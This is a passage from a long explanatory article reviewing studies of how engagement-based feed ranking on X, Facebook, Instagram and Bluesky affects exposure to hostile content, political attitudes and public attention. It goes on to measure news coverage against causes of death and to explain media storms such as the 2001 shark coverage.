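People of both parties followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X's ranking partly counteracted those choices. The average correlation between people's values and what the ranking promoted was −0.15, which is weak, since it means the two shared only about 2 per cent of their variation. When the team repeated the study, the correlation was similar for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The safest conclusion is that the ranking worked against the values of Democrats and was close to neutral for Republicans.

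Likes and reposts can't explain this, because people mostly gave them to posts that matched their values. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. They suggest that Democrats often reply to argue, and that X's model then learns to show them more posts to argue with.

This is possible because the ranking weights replies heavily. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of the engagement they recorded, but in the code Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 likes. Assuming for simplicity that reposts count the same as likes, replies would supply 6.8 × 27 = 184 points for every 93 points from everything else, or about two thirds of the total. With a reply worth ten likes, as in August 2026, their share would be about 42 per cent.

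The evidence for this explanation is thin, however. The team recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, but only about 65 of them were replies, and the correlations for replies are close to zero. X had also not published the weights it was using in autumn 2024. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, a press article about the study, says users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with. The study suggests the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up more than nine tenths of the engagement.

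Values are also an indirect guide to what people want from a feed. Someone who cares about nature may open X for football scores. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) addressed this by letting people set up a feed according to the values they wanted to see in it. These feeds had more posts about other people's welfare than the engagement-based feeds, and the order of posts in the two was unrelated. Because the order was unrelated rather than reversed, the result suggests that engagement ranking mostly ignores what people value and opposes it only in places.

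### Feeds that researchers built themselves

Outsiders can record what X's ranking does, but they can't change it, and it depends on much more than predicted engagement. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues avoided these problems by using Bluesky, a social network whose open design lets anyone build a feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which the team published in Nature in 2026.

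Researchers recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans active on Bluesky and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Meta. Another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", demoted people who post extremely often and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

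The engagement feed amplified political posts and posts expressing moral outrage the most. Before the election, it showed roughly 37 per cent more of them than the chronological feed did, and afterwards nearly 80 per cent more.

People who used the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents. This was partly accurate, since they were seeing more outrage. But they underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts, which the researchers hadn't expected. Their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly.

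After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This is some of the better evidence that users don't need outrage to enjoy a feed, because they were judging weeks of use rather than single posts in a survey. But the diversified feed changed several things at once, so the result can't show whether people were glad to lose the toxic posts, the compulsive posters or both. Bluesky's users also lean left, and many had just seen their candidate lose, which may have affected how much political anger they wanted to see.

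The experiment's great advantage is that the researchers knew exactly what was in each feed. It shows the effect of ranking by engagement without the usual corrections, so it probably overstates the effect that users of a commercial platform would see.

### When the newest posts are worse

The chronological feeds in Meta's 2020 experiments carried more untrustworthy material than the ranked feeds, which penalised it. They also carried more political content, but on Facebook they had less content that was uncivil or contained slurs, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023).

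Quality filters can produce this pattern. Suppose that in every 100 posts, a chronological feed has 10 links to untrustworthy sites and 10 rude posts, and that ranking by engagement would double both. The platform uses a list of untrustworthy sites to remove three quarters of the 20 links, leaving 5. It has no such list for rudeness, which mostly doesn't break its rules, so the 20 rude posts stay. An auditor comparing the two feeds would find half as many untrustworthy links and twice as many rude posts in the ranked one, although ranking by engagement alone would have doubled both.

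Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* that X's ranked feed contained less news than its chronological feed, and that this news came from sources that were less extreme, less in line with users' politics and slightly more reliable. They had predicted the opposite for all three qualities of the sources. In late 2023, they had 243 users spend one week with only the ranked feed and another with only the chronological one, in random order, and recorded more than 800,000 posts.

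Wang and colleagues rated the news sources in people's feeds, whereas in the Twitter audit of February 2023, Milli and colleagues had people rate the posts themselves. This difference could explain why the results seem to contradict each other. By Wang's measure, an angry post with no link wouldn't count as news, and an angry post linking to a respectable newspaper would count as reliable and moderate. X's ranking could easily favour both kinds of post while pushing down links to partisan websites.

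Other audits of X disagree even about whether its ranking favours reliable material. Li and Gao list some that found the ranking amplified low-credibility material, and one that found it favoured toxic posts. X's code, staff and owner have changed during these years, so the findings may all have been correct at the time, but none can be relied on to describe what the ranking does today.

For abusive posts, the answer depends on whether one measures the rate or the total. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, found that people with the ranked feed saw such posts at a slightly lower rate, but saw more of them overall because they looked at more posts. Suppose 1 per cent of posts are abusive in the ranked feed and 1.1 per cent in the chronological one. Someone who sees 1,000 ranked posts sees 10 abusive ones. Someone with the chronological feed, who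 sees 38 per cent fewer posts, sees about 7. A platform can therefore truthfully report that ranking lowers the rate of abusive posts even though its users see more of them.

The unit of analysis can also change the answer. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites as an example a study by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, who used Twitter's internal data. They found that Twitter's ranking amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries they studied, but they found no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much the ranking amplified that politician.

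Both results can occur when a few popular politicians dominate their party's total. If one politician's reach doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 while nine colleagues stay at 1,000 each, the party's total reach rises by 53 per cent, but its typical member gains nothing. The total is the right figure for judging what the public sees, though a backbencher who suspects the ranking of bias should look at the figures for individuals.

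### Do people want the hostile posts?

A defender of engagement ranking could accept all of this and reply that people like hostile posts. On this view, people choose to follow hostile accounts and engage with what those accounts publish, so a feed full of quarrels serves them well.

Whom people follow can't be the whole explanation, because the audits by Milli and Epstein and their colleagues found that ranked feeds were angrier, or further from the user's values, than posts from the accounts the user had chosen. But a defender of ranking can reasonably reply that a user may follow a columnist for the occasional savage post and have no way to ask for only those. A ranking that picks them out would then be giving the user what they wanted.

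That is why it matters that Milli and colleagues asked people about individual posts. People rated the political posts chosen by the ranking lower than those in the chronological feed, the opposite of what we would expect if the ranking were finding political posts they secretly wanted.

Platforms' own surveys seem to support the defender of engagement ranking. In Cunningham's experience, people's answers to most survey questions about posts correlate strongly with their engagement, and often correlate negatively with objective measures of quality. People frequently rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Platforms also try different wordings and keep the questions whose answers match their own standards, which is how they end up with odd ones like "is this good for the world?" So a company that finds its users disapprove of the same things it does may have searched for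 a question that produced that result.

These surveys conflict with the Twitter audit less than they seem to. Milli and colleagues also found that, across all posts, people slightly preferred what the engagement ranking chose. The reverse was true only for political posts. Cunningham's "sensitive" category covers nudity and bad language as well as hyper-partisan politics, and people may well be happy to see the first two. For most posts in a feed, engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable guide to what people say they want, but it fails for political posts, where the consequences for other people are greatest.

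People's behaviour can also overstate how much they want what engagement ranking shows them. McCrosky, Stalinski and their co-authors (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic content from people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, but this doesn't show that they wanted the toxic content. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts arouse curiosity, and people will click to find out what a row is about without necessarily wanting to see more rows. In an earlier version of the study, hiding the most toxic 7 per cent of Facebook content appeared to cut consumption by 20 per cent, though Cunningham doubted the size of that effect.

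*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually choose with recommendations based on what they would ideally choose. People were more likely to pick the first kind and enjoyed them more, but afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. The defender of engagement ranking is right at least about the enjoyment, which is evidence against the claim that people hate what it gives them.

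Participants in the Twitter audit don't seem to have chosen their answers to look respectable, as people may do in surveys, because the feeds they preferred kept just as many attacks on the other party. Their answers seem to reflect honest partisanship, which makes them more credible evidence of what people want but a less attractive basis for a feed.

We also can't tell from the answers why people rejected a post. Respondents said whether they wanted to be shown posts "like" a particular author's, and someone who said no could have been objecting to the tone, the subject, the author or the author's party. People may therefore have rated the political posts lower as much because they dislike their opponents as because they dislike anger. The gap of 0.18 standard deviations is also modest, and it's an average, so plenty of people will have been content with what they were shown.

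None of these studies measured which subjects people think the public ought to hear about. A reader may want fewer posts about a distant famine, and a feed that ranked by stated preferences would show that reader fewer.

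## Does engagement ranking change what people think and feel?

Experiments have found that changing someone's feed can slightly shift their opinions on current issues, their feelings about political opponents and their mood. But the largest experiments on political attitudes, which Meta and outside academics ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election, found no shift.

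### Three months on a different feed

Meta could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor the findings, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that Michael Wagner, who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda".

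In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Andrew Guess and his co-authors gave randomly chosen users a reverse-chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while a comparison group kept the usual ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The chronological feed carried more untrustworthy material, but on Facebook it cut the share of uncivil posts by almost half. The researchers found no significant change in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. People's positions on issues, political knowledge and turnout didn't change detectably either.

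*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment in the project, which tested whether echo chambers polarize people. It followed 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For half of them, Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Such posts fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent of what these users saw, or from 143 to 92 posts on a typical day. Posts from the other side filled less than half of the gap, and posts from politically mixed sources filled the rest. These users engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw.

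None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, roughly enough to move an average person past 5 per cent of the population. They also found no effect in any of 272 planned comparisons within subgroups.

One likely reason is that politics makes up little of what people see on Facebook. For the median user, 6.9 per cent of posts were political, and 55 per cent of those came from like-minded sources. Someone who saw 267 posts a day would see about 18 political ones, about ten of them from like-minded sources. If the demotion affected political posts as much as others, it removed about three of those ten. Nyhan and colleagues add that people get political information from many other places and that opinions are hard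 to shift during a presidential campaign. For ethical reasons they tested only a reduction in like-minded posts, and they acknowledge that an increase might have had a stronger effect.

The project's other tests of the feed also left attitudes unchanged. Removing all reshared posts reduced people's knowledge of the news, because more reshared material came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that cutting exposure to sources of repeated misinformation by about 70 per cent had no measurable effect on attitudes. The average user already saw little of this material. Rizoiu (2026), in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, calls this good science but warns platforms against treating it as proof that moderation is pointless. The experiment could cover only sources that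 Facebook had detected, and Facebook was already removing some falsehoods.

### What Meta changed during the experiment

After the election, Meta made temporary changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 such "break-glass" changes during the chronological feed experiment, and that the paper by Guess and his co-authors didn't mention them. The comparison group therefore had unusually little untrustworthy news in its feed for part of the study. Using a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent between 3 November 2020 and early March 2021.

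In the original experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the ranked feed 59. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked figure by 24 per cent, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The ranked feed would still have contained fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological one, but 22 per cent fewer instead of 41.

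This correction is rough. It may be too large, because the first 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before the drop began. It may also be too small, because election falsehoods were probably surging, so the changes may have removed more than the drop suggests. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

Guess and his co-authors reply that they compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook was using at the time, and that they had acknowledged in their paper that another ranking system might give different results. This fairly answers the charge that the measured difference was wrong. But it doesn't support the broader conclusion some readers drew, that Facebook's ordinary ranking reduces misinformation.

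The dispute also bears on the null results for attitudes, though less strongly. According to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*, Meta also meant to slow viral posts and moderate inflammatory ones more heavily. If Meta succeeded, the ranked feed was calmer than usual, and the experiment had less contrast to detect.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) to run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one, so the researchers could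 measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Switched to chronological | Ranked throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 44.3% | 43.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| Disapproved of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 40.2% | 41.0% |
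| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

Turning the algorithm on raised the first three figures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points before rounding. These estimates are imprecise. The true effect on views of the Trump investigations, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Turning the algorithm off changed none of the figures by more than about one point, a result based on three times as many people.

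Neither switch detectably changed affective polarization, party identification or wellbeing. A person could therefore come to care more about immigration without liking Democrats any less. The shift in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

X's ranked feed showed people more conservative posts and cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27 to 11 per cent. Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted whatever was most engaging, which at that time happened to be conservative. The experiment can't confirm this, because it tested X's whole ranking system, including any preferences of its owner.

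### Why turning it off might do nothing

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it introduces people to accounts that they then choose to follow. Suppose someone follows 40 accounts, none of them run by activists, and the ranked feed leads them to follow 10 more, all run by activists. If they switch to a chronological feed, a fifth of the accounts in it will still belong to activists. Turning the algorithm off therefore can't show what the person's feed, or opinions, would have been like without it.

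The table fits this account. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along, and only the group that stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. At the end of the study, posts from conservative accounts were 60 per cent more common in the chronological feeds of people who had been moved to the ranked feed than in the chronological feeds of people who had not. This comparison uses only the small minority who ran a browser extension.

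People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were also older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also differ in personality, and may respond to it differently.

New follows also can't easily explain the whole shift in opinion. Turning the algorithm on led an extra 3.7 people in 100 to follow a conservative account, but an extra 5.5 in 100 to call the Trump investigations unacceptable. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them, which this count would miss. But the algorithm also showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow, and those posts probably changed some minds directly.

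Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the 2020 chronological feed experiment may have found no effect because Facebook's ranking had already influenced which pages and groups people followed. If so, the null result shows that turning off the algorithm has little effect on people who have used it for years, but it is much weaker evidence of how the algorithm had already affected them. The researchers suggest this may also explain why people who left Facebook altogether in a 2018 experiment became less polarized, since leaving also removes the accounts they followed.

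This explanation doesn't work as well for the experiment on like-minded sources. Facebook demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that people had chosen, and their attitudes still didn't change. Early exposure could have formed lasting opinions, and Nyhan and colleagues say their design can't measure the effects of earlier years on Facebook. But they found no sign that the result depended on how long people had been members.

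A more direct test would add a third group, who lose both the algorithm and the accounts they found through it. Researchers can also randomise which accounts people follow. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes an experiment that encouraged people to follow assigned creators for four months during the 2024 elections. The experiment probably underestimates the effect on long-term followers, because four months may be too short to form a strong attachment to a creator.

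### Changing only the hostile posts

Switching between feeds changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reranked only posts expressing partisan animosity in the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a browser extension, so they didn't need X's permission.

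A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. For the first three days, the researchers only took baseline measurements. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in another. Each experiment had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed.

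Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling, but nobody knows whether the effect would last or grow if the treatment continued.

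People also used the extension to rate their emotions on a similar scale while they were scrolling. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad, and those who saw more were angrier and sadder by similar amounts. By the final survey, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in emotions. Hostile posts therefore seem to affect mood briefly, while the change in feelings about the other party lasted at least until the next day.

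Adding hostile posts had about as much effect as removing them, although the group with posts removed saw 91 per cent fewer than its comparison group and the group with posts added saw only 23 per cent more. People may react more strongly to extra hostility than to its removal, or the similarity may be a coincidence. The plausible range for the warming effect of removing posts, 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, is too wide to show which is true.

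The Facebook experiments may also have left polarization unchanged because they removed too little hostile content. In the comparison group that Nyhan and colleagues studied, only about 3 per cent of posts were uncivil, so even halving that share would remove fewer than two posts in a hundred. The extension on X removed nearly ten in a hundred, though the two teams defined hostility differently. Piccardi and colleagues also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political.

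The experiment shows that hostile posts can make people colder towards the other party. Engagement ranking contributes to this only if it promotes such posts, and Milli and her co-authors found in their Twitter audit that it does. The total effect may still be small. Gauthier and his co-authors compared X's actual ranking with a chronological feed and found no change in affective polarization.

### What a few thousand users can't show

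Creators and newsrooms keep producing for the ranked feed during these experiments because so few people's feeds change. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, and about 11,700 of them were shown fewer like-minded posts as part of an experiment. If a newspaper had a million typical American followers on Facebook, about 50 of them would have been in that group.

People with the altered feed also watched the same television, heard the same arguments at work and chose among the same candidates as the comparison group. Belén Laspra, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that journalists and politicians carry what happens on X into other media, where it reaches people who never use the platform. If a ranked feed makes a minor scandal famous, people with a chronological feed will hear about it too, and comparing the two groups won't reveal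 that effect.

A little notation makes clear what is missing. Let *Y*(*a*, *b*) be a person's average hostility when they have feed *a* and everyone else has feed *b*, with R for ranked and C for chronological. The effect of ranking on the whole system is *Y*(R, R) − *Y*(C, C), which splits into two parts:

[*Y*(R, R) − *Y*(C, R)] + [*Y*(C, R) − *Y*(C, C)]

Experiments on individuals measure the first bracket. The second is the effect of other people's feeds on someone whose own feed stays chronological, and it includes everything that creators, newsrooms and friends do differently. With invented hostility scores, the same experimental result fits very different situations:

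| Own feed ranked, others' ranked | Own feed chronological, others' ranked | Everyone's chronological | Result of the experiment | Effect of ranking on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 0 | +10 |
| 60 | 60 | 63 | 0 | −3 |

In the last row, ranking reduces hostility. This could happen because a chronological feed gives the most exposure to whoever posts most often, and if everyone used one, the most persistent partisans might dominate it. So including the missing part wouldn't necessarily make ranking look worse.

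Experiments that test better rankings have the same limit. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, expect the effects of their changes on polarization to be larger if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because creators would have a reason to adapt. That is reasonable, but their experiment couldn't test it.

### When a null result still counts

Critics of social media can misuse this argument by treating every null result as a sign that the damage is hidden in the wider system. No experiment on individuals could then count as evidence against their claims.

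The Meta experiments count against one popular claim, that people become hostile because of what their own feeds currently show them. If that effect were strong, three months of a substantially different feed should have made some difference. Suppose someone initially considers three possibilities equally likely: ranking is harmless, it harms mainly the people who see it, or it harms society only through the wider system. Suppose also that a null result has a 10 per cent chance of occurring if ranking harms mainly the people who see it, and a 90 per cent chance under either of the other two possibilities.

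| Possibility | Before the null result | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 33% | 47% |
| Direct harm to the people who see it | 33% | 5% |
| Harm only through the wider system | 33% | 47% |

The total probability of harm falls from 67 to 53 per cent. System-wide harm becomes more likely only because direct harm becomes less likely, and it is still no more likely than no harm.

The argument also applies to the experiments that found effects. The shift in opinions on X and the two degrees on the feeling scale are also effects on individuals, so we can't use them to measure what ranking has done to the country. Anyone who dismisses the Facebook results because everyone shares the same media environment can't consistently treat the X results as a measure of the total damage.

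Null results also differ in how much they rule out. The echo chamber experiment could have detected a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on resharing, but the people who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07 per cent of posts, compared with 0.52 per cent in their comparison group. Because the rate was about twice as high, the lack of significance mostly shows that the study was too small to settle whether seeing more hostile posts affects resharing.

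### Changing the feed for whole communities

To measure the effect on the system, a platform would have to change the feed for entire communities and compare them with communities that kept the old feed. It could choose cities, countries or language areas at random. Researchers would survey both users and non-users of the platform, and record what local politicians, newspapers and creators publish before and after the change.

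A more informative version would also vary how many people in each community get the new feed, for instance none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. Researchers could then check whether people who still have the old feed change as more of their neighbours get the new one. Any difference must come from other people's feeds, because their own have stayed the same, and experiments on individuals leave out this kind of effect.

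The experiment would need to run long enough for newsrooms and creators to notice the new rewards and respond, which could take a year or more. Platforms could also assign new members to a feed when they join and track them for several years. That would test the lasting effects of early exposure, though not how newsrooms respond.

The main statistical difficulty is that the number of communities matters more than the number of people. Suppose average warmth towards the other party normally drifts by different amounts in different regions, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. With 25 regions in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

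3 × √(2/25) ≈ 0.85 degrees

An experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 2.4 degrees. That is slightly more than the effect of hiding hostile posts on X. Detecting an effect of 1 degree would take about 140 regions in each group, and surveying millions more people in the same 50 regions would hardly help.

It is easier to find enough small regions, but they influence each other. If most of an Ohio newspaper's online readers live outside Cleveland, the paper won't change its style because Cleveland gets a new feed. Whole countries are better separated, but there are far fewer of them, and an election or a war could outweigh the feed's effect in any one of them. A sensible compromise might be to use many mid-sized language areas with their own press and introduce the new feed in each at a randomly chosen time, so that each area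 can also be compared with itself before the change.

Only a platform could run most versions of this experiment, and outsiders would need to know about every other change the platform made during it. Bagchi and colleagues observe that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, although researchers register their plans in advance. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 emergency changes of 2020 took effect.

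## What happens to public attention as a whole?

Researchers study how a whole society divides its attention by measuring what the media publish, what people search for and how long topics stay popular, because experiments on individual feeds can't show this. These records have no comparison group, so they are better evidence that attention has shifted than of why it shifted.

### Measuring the gap

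To measure attention deformation, take a set of subjects and compare each one's share of coverage, *c*ᵢ, with its share in a benchmark, *b*ᵢ. Then add up the absolute differences and halve the total:

*D* = ½ Σ |*c*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Without the halving, each point would count twice, because every extra point of coverage for one subject is a point missing from others. *D* is the share of coverage that would have to move to other subjects to match the benchmark. For the news site that filled ten slots with Trump when its readers wanted three, *D* is 70 per cent.

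Causes of death are a convenient test because governments count them carefully. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared US deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with the articles three news outlets published about those causes that year. The shares below come from Our World in Data's *Media deaths analysis*, and the last row shows the formula's result for all 15 causes.

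| Cause | Deaths | New York Times | Washington Post | Fox News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29.5% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Cancer | 26.6% | 4.1% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Accidents, except overdoses | 7.8% | 9.7% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Drug overdose | 1.8% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| Homicide | 1.0% | 41.9% | 45.9% | 52.4% |
| Terrorism | under 0.001% | 18.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Nine other causes | 33.3% | 15.8% | 18.9% | 14.6% |
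| ***D*** | | **71.5%** | **71.8%** | **76.2%** |

*D* is 68.5 per cent for a larger collection of over 200 American news sources. The same formula gives a difference of only 14 per cent between the New York Times and Fox News in their coverage of these causes, although the two outlets disagree about most things.

The counts are rough. The article's methods note, also titled *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025), lists the search terms. The homicide search included "killing" and "execution", which also appear in reports about wars. One of the heart disease terms contains a misspelling ("hease"), so the search may have missed some articles. The terrorism figure is the least reliable, because the search found articles about attacks anywhere in the world, including Hamas's attack on Israel that October, while the benchmark includes only the 16 deaths in the United States.

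Our World in Data's most quoted result, that terrorism's share of coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths, is therefore best ignored. It also depends on rounding. The unrounded figure is about 26,000, and Nieman Lab (2019) reported 3,900 from an earlier study. But the gap between coverage and deaths doesn't depend on terrorism or homicide. If we leave both out and recalculate the shares, *D* for the New York Times is still 54 per cent, mainly because accidents and overdoses get 43 per cent of the remaining coverage but cause 10 per cent of the remaining deaths.

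### Should the news match the death register?

One objection is that news is supposed to report the unusual. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) notes that few people care that mortality rates are the same as yesterday. Our World in Data accepts this and says that a newspaper constantly covering kidney failure would soon go out of business.

Deaths are also only one possible benchmark. Counting years of life lost would give more weight to homicides and overdoses, which tend to kill younger people. A benchmark based on what governments could prevent would produce a different result. No benchmark is neutral, so the 71.5 per cent figure does not measure how much of the newspaper's coverage was wrong.

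Readers can still use the figures to see what an outlet's choices imply and decide whether they agree. In 2023 the New York Times published about one article for every 3.5 homicides and one for every 1,560 deaths from heart disease, so a homicide got roughly 450 times as much coverage as one of those deaths. Even if nine in ten of the homicide articles were about something else, it would have got 45 times as much. An editor may well think a murder deserves that much more coverage, but that is a stronger claim than "news is about the unusual".

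The objection also fails to explain how coverage changes. If news is about what's new, a growing risk should get more coverage. The communication researcher Calvin Isch tested this for 14 risks, using 823,406 articles published between 1999 and 2020, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. Isch's *Death in the news* reports that changes in deaths accounted for only about 2 per cent of the changes in coverage. Monthly deaths vary with the seasons, so we shouldn't expect a close match, but 2 per cent is very little.

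People's searches are another possible benchmark. In an earlier version of the analysis, reprinted by the World Economic Forum as *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019), cancer accounted for 37 per cent of Google searches about causes of death but only 13 to 14 per cent of coverage. Heart disease accounted for 2 to 3 per cent of both. By this benchmark, the press neglects cancer but not heart disease. However, searches mostly reflect private worries, and someone looking up a parent's diagnosis may not want more news coverage of cancer.

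The mismatch is much older than social media. In 1979 the psychologists Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic reported that two local American newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease, even though disease killed almost a hundred times as many people.

It's less clear how much skewed coverage distorts what people believe. Our World in Data cites a survey in which 33 per cent of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10 per cent of those who rarely did. But worried people may also seek out crime news. Becker (2024) reports a Technical University of Munich study that found that deaths among people's acquaintances affect their perception of risk more than media coverage does. *D* measures coverage, and the public's sense of proportion may be much better.

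### The summer of the shark

In July 2001 a bull shark bit off the right arm of eight-year-old Jesse Arbogast a few feet from the shore at Pensacola, Florida. Shark attacks normally got little national coverage, but after this one they dominated American news. At the end of the month *Time* put a shark on its cover and called the season the "Summer of the Shark".

The International Shark Attack File, a register kept at the University of Florida, later published its figures for the year. Cayman Compass' *2001 shark attacks bloody but not a record* (2002) gives the worldwide totals, and Fox News' *Shark attacks were down in 2001 believe it or not* (2002) gives the American ones:

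| | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprovoked attacks worldwide | 85 | 76 |
| Deaths worldwide | 12 | 5 |
| Attacks in the United States | 54 | 55 |
| Attacks in Florida | 38 | 37 |

Attacks worldwide fell from 85 to 76, so an increase can't explain the coverage. The fall doesn't mean the sea had become safer. If attacks happen independently of each other, chance alone would typically make two such years differ by about √(85 + 76), or 13.

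The year 2000 may also be a poor comparison. *Chumming for Chumps at Tampa Shark Conference* (2002), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, objects that 2000 was itself a record year and blames limits on shark fishing for a longer rise in attacks. In Times Higher Education's *Eyewitness* (2001), George Burgess, who ran the register, attributed the increase in 2000 to more people spending time in the water and the internet making attacks easier to report. Whatever the cause, a rise over several years can't explain why the coverage took off in July 2001 rather than the summer before, when there were about as many attacks in America and more than twice as many deaths worldwide.

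The shark coverage came before Facebook existed, and it is hard to think of anyone who would have planned it. Florida's hotels stood to lose from it. Each newsroom had a terrible story about a child at a time of year when Congress is quiet and many readers are at the beach, and newsrooms then treated the next bite off Florida as another episode. "It had a life of its own," Burgess said in early September, as quoted in Beachapedia's *This Year's Only Average for Shark Attacks* (2001). The terrorist attacks of 11 September ended the coverage days later.

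### Why coverage surges

News coverage of sharks fits a pattern that the German researchers Hans Mathias Kepplinger and Johanna Habermeier described in 1995. They found that after a spectacular event, such as a major earthquake or accident, newspapers reported more events of the same kind even when such events had not become more common. The first event gives reporters a category for minor incidents that they would not have reported before.

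Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave call the larger surges media storms. In a 2014 paper based on American and Belgian newspapers, they proposed a definition that researchers can apply to any archive. Coverage of an item counts as a storm if it rises by at least 150 per cent from one week to the next, takes up at least a fifth of the news agenda, and stays high for at least a week. An item with 8 per cent of the front page would have to reach 20 per cent.

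One explanation for media storms is that newsrooms change how they work. Reporters first rush to an unexpected event. Editors then keep them there because they have already paid for hotel rooms and found sources, and because their rivals are still there. Editors also lower their usual standard for what counts as news when something is connected to the story. They may treat their rivals' coverage as evidence, as in an information cascade, but a storm can grow even if everyone is right about the facts.

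In a later study of congressional hearings, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues found that the same amount of coverage affected Congress more during a media storm than outside one. Fifty articles about a problem may lead to a hearing if they appear within a fortnight, but not if they are spread over two years.

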